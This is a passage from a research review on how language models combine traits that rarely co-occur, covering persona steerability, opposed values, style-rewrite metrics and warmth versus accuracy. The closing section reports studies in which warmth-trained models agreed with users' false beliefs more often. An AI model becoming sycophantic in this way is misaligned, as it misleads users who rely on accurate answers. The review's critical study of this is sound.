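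Suppose each respondent had settled in advance on one option from each pair, whatever the question. Write *a* for the choice between horse and bear, *a′* for tiger and cat, *b* for growls and whinnies, and *b′* for snorts and meows. The total for that respondent is:

a′b′ + a′b + ab′ − ab = a′(b′ + b) + a(b′ − b)

Since *b* and *b′* are each +1 or −1, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The total is therefore always 2 or −2, and the average over any group must lie between those values. A result above 2 means the choices weren't fixed in advance in this way.

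| Question | 81 people | ChatGPT, asked to be imaginative | ChatGPT, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger or cat, snorts or meows | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Tiger or cat, growls or whinnies | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Horse or bear, snorts or meows | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Horse or bear, growls or whinnies | −0.78 | −0.80 | −0.85 |
| Total (first three minus the fourth) | 2.42 | 2.25 | 3.09 |

Gemini's totals were 2.12 with the imaginative prompt and 4, the highest possible, with the neutral one. Both chatbots also reached 4 when the researchers guided them through the questions in conversation.

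These totals exceed 2 because the choice of animal depends on the sounds available. With the imaginative prompt, ChatGPT chose the tiger 62% of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but only 15% of the time when they were snorts and meows. This dependence does not require a human-like concept of animals, since a list with four entries (horses whinny, horses snort, tigers growl, cats meow) would score 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4, more than any total in the table. A higher total may only mean that the respondent follows well-known facts more closely.

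Sienicki (2026) objects to the comparison with physics. A physical test of the inequality assumes that the system's hidden state doesn't depend on which measurement the experimenters choose. A language model receives the question in its prompt, so its internal state will normally depend on the question. A total of 4 also can't indicate especially strong quantum entanglement, because quantum theory allows at most 2√2, or about 2.83. Sienicki considers it safer to interpret the answers as strongly dependent on context.

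Aerts and colleagues argue that their claim is about meaning, not physical distance. They use "entanglement" to mean that words in a combination don't behave as independent parts. They also take a total above 2 as proof that no single classical probability model covers all the answers. The mathematics supports the second point, but it applies equally to the list with four entries. The test can show that people and chatbots both respond to context, but not that they form combined concepts in the same way.

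The 81 answers to each question weren't independent, as those of 81 people would be, because the prompts asked the chatbots to repeat the test many times within a session. The published table for the neutral prompt also gives 22% to "The Cat Whinnies", which would make the total 3.53. The reported total of 3.09 is correct only if those answers were "The Cat Growls". In *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) have since measured the same quantity in models whose sizes differ by a factor of about ten thousand, and compared it with the models' scores for general knowledge and hallucination. Even if the quantity were strongly related to those scores, it would still be unclear what it implies about concepts.

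### Why a good judge may be a poor performer

A model could answer all these questions sensibly and still write a poor column as a liberal hawk. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that, even for single words, models matched people much better when rating properties than when producing them. When models rated how strongly they associate nouns with things such as emotion, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.78. When models had to produce the properties on their own, the best correlation was about 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.97.

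Models can also fail to use what they have just stated correctly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It found that models often answered the key questions about a concept correctly but lacked the understanding that those answers would indicate in a person. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in decisions. In its test, Google's Gemma 2 calculated the value of each option by a standard method and then chose one, and the researchers scored the two steps separately.

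A model has many more chances to fail when it writes a column than when it judges one. Judging requires one answer about a finished text, while writing requires the model to maintain both traits for hundreds of words, and at each point the typical liberal argument may be the more probable continuation. If each of 20 sentences had an independent 5% chance of slipping into that argument, only about 36% of columns would avoid it throughout (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The model might still recognise each slip if asked about it afterwards.

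The abilities to recognise and to enact a combination are connected. Dierking and colleagues found that recognition training restored much of their models' ability to take either side. Researchers could find out which ability a model lacks by having it write columns for an atypical pair of traits and then judge them in a new conversation, without being told who wrote them. If the model judges that its columns lack the second trait, it has trouble enacting the combination. If it accepts columns that human readers reject, its judgement is also at fault, and the model may be overextending.

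## Personas whose traits seldom occur together in surveys

Liu and colleagues tested models' performance rather than their judgement, by having them write as people with an atypical pair of traits and counting how often the writing supported the requested view. This is the most direct early test of atypical pairs, but it is now dated, because all seven models it tested are from 2023.

### How survey data supplied the pairs

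Each persona combined a demographic label, such as "political liberal", with a stance on an issue. Both came from Pew's American Trends Panel, whose members report their background as well as their opinions. Liu and colleagues used three pairs of labels: liberal and conservative, white and Black, male and female. For each pair, they looked for relevant questions on which the two groups differed most and turned the answers at opposite ends of the scale into stances. For example, one political stance is that the American military should be much larger, and the opposite stance is that it should be much smaller. A persona is congruous if people with the label are more likely than others to take the stance, and incongruous if they are less likely.

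The study excluded any stance that fewer than 5% of a group held, to keep incongruous personas separate from contradictory ones. It also excluded stances that fewer than 25% or more than 75% of all respondents held. The traits in the remaining incongruous pairs are therefore negatively correlated, but the pairs are not extremely rare.

This left 20 stances for each pair of labels. For every stance, each model wrote 50 statements from each of five prompts: one with the stance alone, and two for each label, one with the label first and one with the stance first. The models wrote 105,000 statements in all. The prompts asked for things that the person would agree with but others would not.

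The steerability score is the percentage of statements that GPT-4 judged to support the requested stance rather than its opposite. To check GPT-4's judgments, Liu and colleagues had American voters label 1,200 statements. GPT-4's agreement with the voters was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the full set is probably lower, because the check left out ambiguous statements and two of the seven models.

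GPT-4 and the voters often disagreed about statements that mentioned both stances. One example was that undocumented immigrants should be able to become citizens, but only after a rigorous background check and a significant fine. GPT-4 classified this as support for citizenship, while the voters thought it more likely to come from someone who wanted stricter enforcement. A conservative who favours a path to citizenship might well write such a sentence, so GPT-4's judgments are least reliable on some of the statements that matter most here.

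### What the clashing label changed

Models supported the requested stance less often when the label clashed with it:

| Topic | Stance alone | With a fitting label | With a clashing label | Gap between labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 points |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 points |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 points |

The three gaps average 9.7 points. The first column is the most useful because it shows that the models could argue for a larger army when the prompt said nothing else about the writer. Adding a fitting label changed the political score by less than a point, while adding a clashing one lowered it by almost 16. The score was already high, so a fitting label could not have raised it much, but the two labels' effects still differ in size when we convert the averages to odds. The clashing label cut the odds of supporting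 the stance from about 11 to 1 to about 3 to 1, and the fitting one raised them only to about 12 to 1.

Suppose a model told only to write as a liberal would support the hawkish stance in 10% of its statements. If, when told to write as a liberal hawk, it followed only the label in 19% of its statements and only the stance in the rest, its score would be 0.19 × 10 + 0.81 × 91.6 ≈ 76%, close to the average Liu and colleagues found. They don't report scores for the labels alone, so we can't check the 10% figure.

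The gap varied widely. GPT-3.5 scored about the same with a fitting gender label (98.0%) as with a clashing one (98.6%), and it had almost no gap for race, but its score for politics fell from 100% to 83.5%. A model can therefore combine some atypical pairs almost perfectly and still do noticeably worse on others. The other six models had political gaps of 9 to 26 points. The difference between the two labels was statistically significant for 72% of the pairings of a model with a political stance.

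The more the two groups differed on a stance in the survey, the more the models' performance dropped when the label clashed with it, with a correlation of about 0.57. This is the study's best evidence that the statistical relation between the traits matters, not just the presence of a second instruction. But the most divisive stances may also be difficult for other reasons, such as being offensive to some readers.

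When the prompt contained no label, models scored lowest on gender, probably in part because several of the gender stances deny a claim. One, for example, denies that higher standards for female candidates are a reason why fewer women hold high office. Without a label, the open models (all except GPT-3.5) supported that stance only 50% to 58% of the time, little more than chance.

### Did preference tuning cause the gap?

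Preference tuning could make atypical combinations rarer, through typicality bias, or more common, by rewarding models that follow instructions. The Tülu 2 models, which exist in versions with and without preference tuning, offer a partial test. These are their scores for politics:

| | Fitting label | Clashing label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, supervised fine-tuning only | 90.0% | 63.8% | 26.2 points |
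| Small model, with preference tuning | 93.5% | 69.5% | 24.0 points |
| Large model, supervised fine-tuning only | 86.3% | 75.6% | 10.7 points |
| Large model, with preference tuning | 90.6% | 81.5% | 9.1 points |

Preference tuning raised the scores for clashing personas by 4 to 7 points in all six comparisons across the three topics. It raised the scores for fitting personas by about as much, so the average gap barely changed (from 14.7 to 15.1 points in the small model and from 6.6 to 6.1 in the large one). Preference tuning therefore didn't create the gap, and on this measure the reward for following instructions seems to have outweighed any bias toward typical answers.

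However, the tuned versions of both Tülu models wrote less diverse statements. Liu and colleagues measured diversity by how much the statements for one persona differed in meaning. Steerability doesn't measure this, so a model could score 100% on it by writing 50 versions of the same sentence. GPT-3.5 had the highest steerability and by far the lowest diversity, 0.19 compared with 0.35 to 0.54 for the others.

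### Do the successful statements still show the label?

The steerability score does not measure use of the label, so models could have scored well without using it. Two other measures, which cover only statements that supported the requested stance, give some idea of whether this happened.

Liu and colleagues deleted phrases such as "As a politically conservative individual" and tested whether a classifier could still tell statements written with a label from those written without one. It scored 0.655 for incongruous personas and 0.624 for congruous ones. The label therefore left a trace in the text, and a slightly stronger one when the persona was incongruous. But the trace could be an apologetic tone rather than anything recognisably liberal.

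The second measure, exaggeration, is how far the text overplays features associated with the group. It was lower for incongruous personas, at 0.114 compared with 0.146 for congruous ones. Liu and colleagues see this as a benefit because the models caricature the group less. It could equally mean that the stance had weakened the other trait. To distinguish between these explanations, a judge would have to score how liberal each statement sounds as well as how hawkish. Those scores would also give a true measure of whether the statements express both traits.

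Diversity was slightly lower for incongruous personas too (0.416 compared with 0.431), although the margins of error overlap.

### Other explanations for the gap

Liu and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralise from the label. Most liberals oppose a larger army, so the word "liberal" makes a model more likely to write text opposing it, even when the prompt describes a liberal who supports it. The finding that more divisive stances produced larger gaps is consistent with this explanation, but at least three others are worth considering.

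If developers have given their models political leanings, those leanings can explain why some stances are harder to steer a model toward than others, but not why the same stance gets harder when the persona's label changes. Every stance appeared with both labels, so a leaning against a stance would lower scores for congruous and incongruous personas alike. The models tuned with human feedback were easiest to steer toward stances common among liberals and women, but the models' own survey answers were a poor guide to how easily they could be steered. Models were easier to steer toward the side they had picked in a multiple-choice question only 51.5% of the time.

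A similar objection applies to refusals as an explanation, since the model would have to refuse the combination of traits while accepting the stance itself. GPT-3.5 supported nearly every political stance when it fitted the persona's label, so it didn't generally refuse those stances. Without separate counts of refusals, though, we can't rule out that it refused some combinations.

The scoring is a more serious problem, because GPT-4 had to assign every statement to one of two stances, even if the statement was vague. If it split the vague statements evenly, a score of 76% could mean that 24% of the statements argued for the wrong side, or that 48% argued for neither. A model that overgeneralises would produce the first result, and one that weakens both traits would produce the second. Liu and colleagues give examples of models that took the stereotypical side, so the first does happen, but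 they don't say how often. Letting GPT-4 answer "neither" would distinguish the two.

Their explanation also concerns what models learned from text, while the measure of incongruity comes from surveys, and a combination could be rarer or more common in text than in surveys. People who call themselves liberals in print may be more partisan than those who do so in surveys, which would make liberal hawks even rarer in text. Or writers may mention being liberal mainly when they disagree with other liberals, which would make liberal hawks more common there. Anyone with access to a model's training data could count how often each label occurs near each stance and test whether these counts predict the gaps better than the survey does.

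The study included no human-written statements for comparison. Real liberals who want a larger army may have reservations about it, and GPT-4 might score some of their sentences as opposition. If so, part of the 16.6-point gap would reflect accurate portrayal. Pew could ask respondents who hold these views to explain them in a sentence or two, and GPT-4 could score their answers. Without that comparison, the gap shows that models follow the instruction less well when the traits clash, but not that they do worse than people would.

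### Newer models and unusual people

In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (November 2026), Chu, Pong and colleagues used the same surveys for a different task. They had three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predict individual respondents' answers. They call a respondent incongruous if that person's answer differs from the group's most common one, which was true in 61% of cases. With ordinary prompts, the models predicted congruous answers only 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points more accurately than incongruous ones.

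The problem may still exist despite this result. The prompts described the respondent's background but not the unusual opinion, so the models had to guess it. They were right less than 30% of the time for both typical and atypical respondents, which left little room to do worse on the atypical ones. Chu and colleagues then trained the models with a method that draws on the respondent's other answers. Accuracy rose to between 34% and 41%, but a gap of 1.5 to 3.3 points remained.

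Their figures for politics need caution because the trained Llama model's overall accuracy, 48.4%, can't be an average of the 17.9% for congruous respondents and the 12.3% for incongruous ones.

*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) covers a wider range of recent models but studies the opposite task, in which the model infers what a user is like. It tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, on 150 user profiles. When a profile fitted common stereotypes, 44.8% of the models' inferences went beyond the evidence, compared with 37.0% when it went against them. All 12 models showed a difference in this direction.

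Part of the difference came from fewer stereotyped inferences, but the models also made fewer outright fabrications (29.4% compared with 32.1%). People, by contrast, tend to invent more when they describe someone with a surprising combination of traits, such as a Harvard-educated carpenter. The comparison is loose, because a model that infers facts about a user has no reason to explain how the person's traits came together. Still, the result suggests that atypical information can make a model stereotype less, as did the lower exaggeration scores in the 2024 study.

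### Two opposed values at once

Some researchers have instructed models with pairs of values instead of labels and stances. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle, in which neighbouring values serve similar goals and opposite values conflict. Power, for example, lies opposite universalism, concern for all people and for nature. The theory bases these conflicts on motives, not on how often people hold both values, so these pairs may be less strictly anticorrelated than those from surveys.

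Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, told ten models to answer as a person who "strongly values" or "slightly rejects" particular things. A judge model scored each answer on each value separately, by ranking it against texts that expressed that value with known strength. The researchers compared these scores with those of the model's ordinary answers.

When the two values were similar, their effects roughly added up. Asking for a lot of one and a little of the other moved the two scores in about that proportion. When the values were opposed, one value's effect tended to dominate. This was clearest when the model was instructed to reject both. Rejecting conformity and hedonism together should lower both scores, but often one fell sharply while the other barely fell or rose slightly.

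That looks like dominance, but each value's behaviour on its own could explain some of it. When Kim and colleagues tested single values, hedonism was easy to raise and hard to lower, while conformity hardly moved in either direction. A joint request would therefore probably shift the two values unequally even if they don't interfere with each other. A fair test would compare the joint result with the sum of the two separate effects.

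Some prompts also gave the models five values at once, with the strongest positive wording for one of them. That value shaped the answers most, and the values the prompt rejected usually weakened without turning negative. In one case, strong universalism reduced conformity even though the prompt asked for some. Prompt writers may therefore be able to rebalance an atypical pair by asking for the weaker trait more forcefully. The published averages can't show how often a single answer expressed both values, because they would look the same if half the answers favoured one value and half favoured the other.

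Models can express the values separately. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, placed ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in dilemmas between opposed values. Arguing as a stakeholder on one side moved the models' answers the expected way in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. When an instruction told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to follow "a single supreme principle", the chosen value came first in all 20 tests, even when it was power or hedonism, which both models normally put at or near the bottom. These prompts support only one side at a time, so they provide a baseline for testing opposed pairs but don't show how models combine them.

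In *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026), the researchers steered each of three assistants toward one value while a simulated user argued for an opposing one over ten turns. Without steering, the assistants favoured universalism over power and self-direction over security. When the assistant and user disagreed, the side that matched this default usually prevailed, and steering that worked at first often faded or reversed. If the same happens when one persona holds both values, the trait closer to the model's default will become more prominent as the text gets longer. A test with single statements, like the one from 2024, would not detect this shift.

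### Do the effects of single traits add up?

Under the product rule described earlier, the effects of separate traits add up in log-odds. If "liberal" triples the odds of one answer over another, it should triple them whatever other traits the prompt includes. We could then predict a model's behaviour with any combination of traits from its behaviour with each trait alone.

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how stating a person's attributes changed which of two answers open models chose. They tested 57 attributes, from age to risk tolerance. They then inserted the same kind of statement into a full profile of a person and left the rest of the profile unchanged. In base models, the statement had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone.

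With a loss this large, the simple product rule fails badly, at least in this setting. For example, a trait that by itself would move a model from an even choice to choosing the first answer 73% of the time would move it only to between 50.5% and 52.5% inside a full profile.

The reason is less clear. The rest of the profile may change what the trait implies, just as knowing that someone is a carpenter changes what we infer from their Harvard degree. Alternatively, any single sentence may have less influence in a long prompt, whatever it says. Zhou and colleagues note that their tests can't separate these causes. The effects that remained were also so small that numerical rounding could distort them.

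A smaller experiment used only two pieces of information, a country (the United States or India) and a preference about matters such as risk or planning. It tested whether the country had less influence when the preference was relevant to the question. Compared with the base models, training reduced the country's relative influence in three models, increased it in one and had no clear effect in two. There may therefore be no general rule about which of two traits dominates.

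Zhou and colleagues didn't select traits that clash, so we can't tell from their results whether anticorrelated pairs add up less well than others. The 2024 personas had only two parts, and a clashing label still had a large effect. Researchers could connect the two findings by starting with a liberal hawk and adding neutral details one at a time, to see whether the label or the stance loses influence first. More detail doesn't automatically make a persona more accurate. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found no clear overall gain from describing eight attributes of real respondents.

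### Order and wording

People give more weight to a category when it follows "which are", so the order of two traits might also affect a model's output. Liu and colleagues wrote every labelled persona in both orders but report only combined scores. A reanalysis of their published data could show whether a model's responses differ between a liberal who wants a larger army and a supporter of a larger army who is a liberal.

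Other studies also suggest that the format of a persona prompt matters. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that Llama 3 predicted people's ratings of texts less accurately from a list of attributes than from a description in full sentences. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), presenting the persona through an interview helped reduce stereotypes and increase diversity. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared ways of revealing the same trait, such as stating it outright or letting it appear in a chat history. Average answers were similar across these cues, but the differences between groups varied. The size of the gap for incongruous personas could therefore also depend on the format.

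Models seem to follow a trait more reliably when it is stated outright. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studied conversations in which users named their own group but then mentioned things stereotypically associated with another. The stereotypes influenced the models less than when users had not named a group. Gemma was a partial exception, because it mentioned the stereotyped group more often in its answers to indirect questions. However, the incongruous personas from 2024 still scored lower even though the prompts stated both parts outright, so explicit wording does not fully solve the problem.

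Results from one wording may also fail to carry over to another. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much training strengthens or weakens each trait's effect under some wordings, then applied those estimates to a different wording. In all six pairs of models they tested, new estimates made for that wording predicted the answers better.

None of these comparisons isolates the word "but". Lee and colleagues found that rewording "both A and B" made little difference to how models combined two opposed roles, which might suggest that the conjunction doesn't matter much. However, speakers use "but" to mark the second trait as surprising given the first, and they usually put their main point after it. A model that has learned this pattern might give the second trait more weight in "a liberal but also a hawk" than in "a liberal and a hawk". Four prompts could test this, using each conjunction with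 the traits in both orders, if the judge scores both traits.

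## Requests for writing styles that usually pull apart

Style is easier to score than a persona's opinions. A program can compute a text's reading difficulty or formality with a fixed formula, while opinions need a judge, and judges disagree about mixed statements. Formal texts tend to be harder to read, so "make this harder to read but less formal" asks for an atypical combination. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) gave models many such requests in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*.

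### Measuring how far a rewrite misses

The models had to rewrite existing texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and television recaps. Chang and colleagues measured each text's length, reading difficulty, formality and variety of vocabulary, and rescaled each measure so that nearly all of their 8,303 texts fell between 0 and 1. For reading difficulty, 0 corresponds to an American school grade of 2.8 and 1 to a grade of 12.9.

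Each text then has a position on these scales, and a request is a move from that position to a goal. Three numbers, all of which should be as low as possible, describe how far the rewrite misses:

- Steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the result.
- Miscalibration is the part of the error that lies along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested move.
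- Orthogonality is the part of the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved.

Suppose a text starts at (0.5, 0.5), where the first number is difficulty and the second is formality. A user wants it harder and less formal, with a goal of (0.7, 0.3), but the model's version lands at (0.7, 0.6). The difficulty is right, but the text has become more formal. The steering error is:

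√((0.7 − 0.7)² + (0.3 − 0.6)²) = 0.30

The requested move has a length of 0.283. The error has a component of 0.212 along the direction of that move and another of 0.212 at right angles to it. Miscalibration is the first component divided by the length of the requested move, or 0.212/0.283 = 0.75. Orthogonality is the second component divided by the distance the text moved, or 0.212/0.224 = 0.95.

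The same request could go wrong in other ways:

| Outcome | Result | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, formality reversed | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Harder, formality unchanged | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Both changes too weak | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Text returned unchanged | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both changes reversed | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.42 | 1.50 | 0 |

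Dropping one trait and weakening both give the same steering error but different orthogonality. Low orthogonality alone doesn't mean the model succeeded, because a model can also score low by doing nothing or by doing the exact opposite of what the user asked.

When a user asks for only one property, orthogonality measures side effects, or changes in properties the user didn't mention. When the user asks for both, it also measures how unevenly the model followed the two parts of the request.

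### Harder to read but less formal

The main test had 2,048 requests, each to change three of the four properties. The prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and the scoring grouped changes into the same steps. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random results. Larger models matched the requested size of a change more closely. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Orthogonality improved much less, and even the best model had a median of 0.718.

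Difficulty and formality usually rise together, and four language models did worse when asked to move them in opposite directions than in the same direction. Llama 3.3 70B had a steering error of 0.404 on requests such as "harder to read and more formal" and 0.535, about a third larger, on requests such as "harder to read and less formal". The other three models were GPT-4.1, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3 32B.

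Side effects can explain the difference. When asked for a harder text with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make the text more formal too. If that drift adds 0.1 to formality, the model only has to add another 0.1 to meet a request for 0.2 more formality, but it has to remove 0.3 to meet a request for 0.2 less.

The source of the drift is less clear. Chang and colleagues analysed rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B and removed the changes that the source text and the instruction could explain. Many of the remaining correlations between properties had the opposite sign from those in the source texts. So the model doesn't simply carry over the correlations in the texts it receives, though it may have learned others from its much larger training data. The comparison of the two kinds of request also covers only one pair of properties, so it can't show whether the gap grows as the correlation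 gets stronger, as it did for personas drawn from surveys.

### Better prompts and more attempts

Chang and colleagues tried several prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Some listed specific edits, such as avoiding contractions, and some asked the model to plan its edits first. Others told it to change nothing else, even if the result sounded unnatural. Listing edits without forbidding other changes reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe with every prompt.

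Best-of-N sampling worked better. In this method, a model writes N versions and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. Its median orthogonality fell to 0.673, also better than any model's in one attempt. But each further doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts can't have brought it below about 0.25.

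This suggests that the model can write better versions than it usually does, which fits the idea that training leaves some combinations possible but improbable. But using best-of-N as a remedy requires a numerical goal and a formula for each trait, and someone who wants a column by a liberal hawk has neither.

A system can also revise a draft instead of discarding it. In *C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), classifiers score each draft, and a second model prompts a rewrite to correct the attributes furthest from their targets. A penalty discourages changes to the other attributes. Because the classifiers learned from examples, however, they may link formality and difficulty in the same way as the model whose drafts they score.

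### What reinforcement learning changed

Since good rewrites were possible but rare, Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make them more common. They rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for a low steering error on difficulty and formality. Every training request changed one of these properties and left the other alone. These are the average scores on 1,024 new requests of the same kind:

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
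|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The trained model came much closer to the goal in one attempt than the original did in 128. Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, but the original had an unfair advantage on that measure because it returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged, which the trained model no longer did. If each of those copies counts as zero, the original's real rewrites averaged about 0.169 (0.147/0.868), slightly worse than the trained model's score.

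When the reward covered only miscalibration, orthogonality rose to 0.366 because nothing stopped the other property from drifting. When the reward covered only orthogonality, that measure fell to 0.025, but miscalibration reached 1.463, worse than returning every text unchanged.

The researchers then gave the trained model requests that named both properties, which it had not seen in training. Average orthogonality was:

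| | Before training | Before training, best of 128 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.322 |
| Opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.005 |

Chang and colleagues see the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the two properties independently and to handle anticorrelated requests better. Independent control is plausible, but these averages hardly support the claim about anticorrelated requests. The score for those requests improved by only 0.013, while the score for correlated requests, which are easier, got worse by 0.106 and accounted for nearly 90% of the change in the gap.

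This could happen if the original model tended to raise difficulty and formality together, which helps when the user wants both. Training on one property at a time may have weakened that tendency without teaching the model to adjust both by the right amounts. Both averages may also have risen because the model stopped producing copies, which count as zero.

The trained model may still have become better at anticorrelated requests overall. Orthogonality depends only on the direction of a move, so a rewrite that goes further in the same imperfect direction can end up closer to the goal. But showing that a remedy works for atypical pairs requires both a smaller gap and a better score for those pairs.

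### What the formulas miss

Formulas are useful for measuring formality and reading difficulty because they don't rely on the assumption that formal texts are difficult. A judge model's ratings might, and it could then rate a simple formal letter as informal. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two versions was harder to read or more formal, its answers matched the formulas' results only about 73% of the time on each question, compared with about 50% for guessing. We can't tell from this whether the model or the formulas were right more often, but anyone can check how a formula reached its result.

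The formula for reading difficulty is:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Neither formula accounts for what the words mean, so a subtle argument in short words counts as easy and a slang noun counts as formal.

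For example, when asked to make a news article less formal, the trained model replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted", and the formality score dropped by 17.3 points. But filler words lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which added 3.9 grades to the reading level. Shorter words took off only 1.2, so the level rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6. By these formulas, the new version is less formal but harder to read, though many people would probably find it easier.

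The formulas also don't measure whether the rewrite keeps the original meaning. Chang and colleagues rejected rewrites that were unrelated to the source, but their test checked only whether both texts could describe the same events. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that models often miss a requested reading level and often change the meaning.

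Some combinations, such as formal and easy to read, may be difficult for any writer. In English, nouns tend to be longer than pronouns, so replacing "he" with "the individual" raises both the formality score and the reading grade level. When Llama 3.1 8B, before training, was asked to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read, it turned "I know x from high school" into a sentence about "the individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". Across the post, syllables per word rose from 1.1 to 1.7, which added about seven grades to the reading level.

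The trained model used longer words, averaging 1.4 syllables, which added about 3.5 grades, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which took off 3.9. The result was more formal and slightly easier to read. Chang and colleagues chose this example because it showed the largest improvement, so it proves that the combination is possible but not that the model usually achieves it.

The researchers also assumed that every goal was reachable, though they limited each property separately and didn't check whether the combinations were possible. They didn't ask people to attempt the same rewrites. If professional editors also missed anticorrelated goals by more than other goals, part of the gap would be due to the English language.

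Readers may also resist some combinations. In *Style is NOT a single variable* (2019), a model generated text for each combination of positive or negative sentiment with politeness or impoliteness, and people rated how appropriate the style was. They gave lower ratings to text that was meant to be positive but impolite, or negative but polite. The ratings resembled the correlations between these styles in human writing. The model may have written these combinations badly, or the raters may have found them odd even when well written. For example, affectionate insults between friends are positive and impolite, but a stranger might not recognise the affection.

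### Warm but accurate

Developers often want an assistant to be both warm and accurate. The two are compatible, but people sometimes soften the truth or tell white lies to spare someone's feelings. Warmer human writing may therefore tend to be less accurate, at least where being accurate means telling someone they are wrong.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested whether making a model warmer makes it less accurate. The figures below come from the revised version, published in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the facts. The researchers then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

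The original models had error rates between 4% and 35% across tasks. After training, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but these four averages are all below 10. The difference in error rate between the warm and original models was larger when the user expressed sadness (11.9 points) or stated a false belief (11 points). The warm models were thus more prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when the users are wrong.

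Several controls suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

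They then used a system prompt to ask three of the original models to be warm. Errors again rose in some cases, by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B when users stated false beliefs, but the effect was weaker and less consistent than with training. The prompt instructed the model to change only its style and did not mention accuracy.

This evidence about atypical pairs is only indirect, because the models learned or were given one trait and the other changed as a side effect. Similarly, asking for a harder text can also make it more formal, and rewarding one property can make another change unintentionally. A model told to be both warm and accurate might keep both traits, because the instruction mentions both.

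The cause of the errors is also in dispute. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter models on a larger set of similar conversations, using either the original answers or versions rewritten to be warm. Training on the original answers often lowered accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. On a test of common falsehoods, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either version. On medical questions, the results for the two versions never differed by more than a point. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the loss comes from training on conversations that differ from the test questions.

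This result seems to contradict the cold-training control, but both could be right. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning of this kind, and Llama 8B was the only model in the earlier study to lose general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also tested falsehoods and medicine with multiple-choice questions, which leave a warm model less room to soften its answer than the open questions in the earlier study.

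### Asking for both

Shi and colleagues also tested system prompts on two models, including some that combined warmth and accuracy. In one, they asked for warmth and encouragement "while providing accurate and helpful answers". In another, they put accuracy first and warmth second. In a third, called "guardrailed warmth", they limited sympathy to one or two sentences and told the model never to agree with a false claim just to be supportive. For comparison, they tested a minimal prompt that required accuracy and banned emotional language, and the earlier study's request for warmth. GPT-4o rated the empathy of answers to a separate set of counselling questions from 1 to 5.

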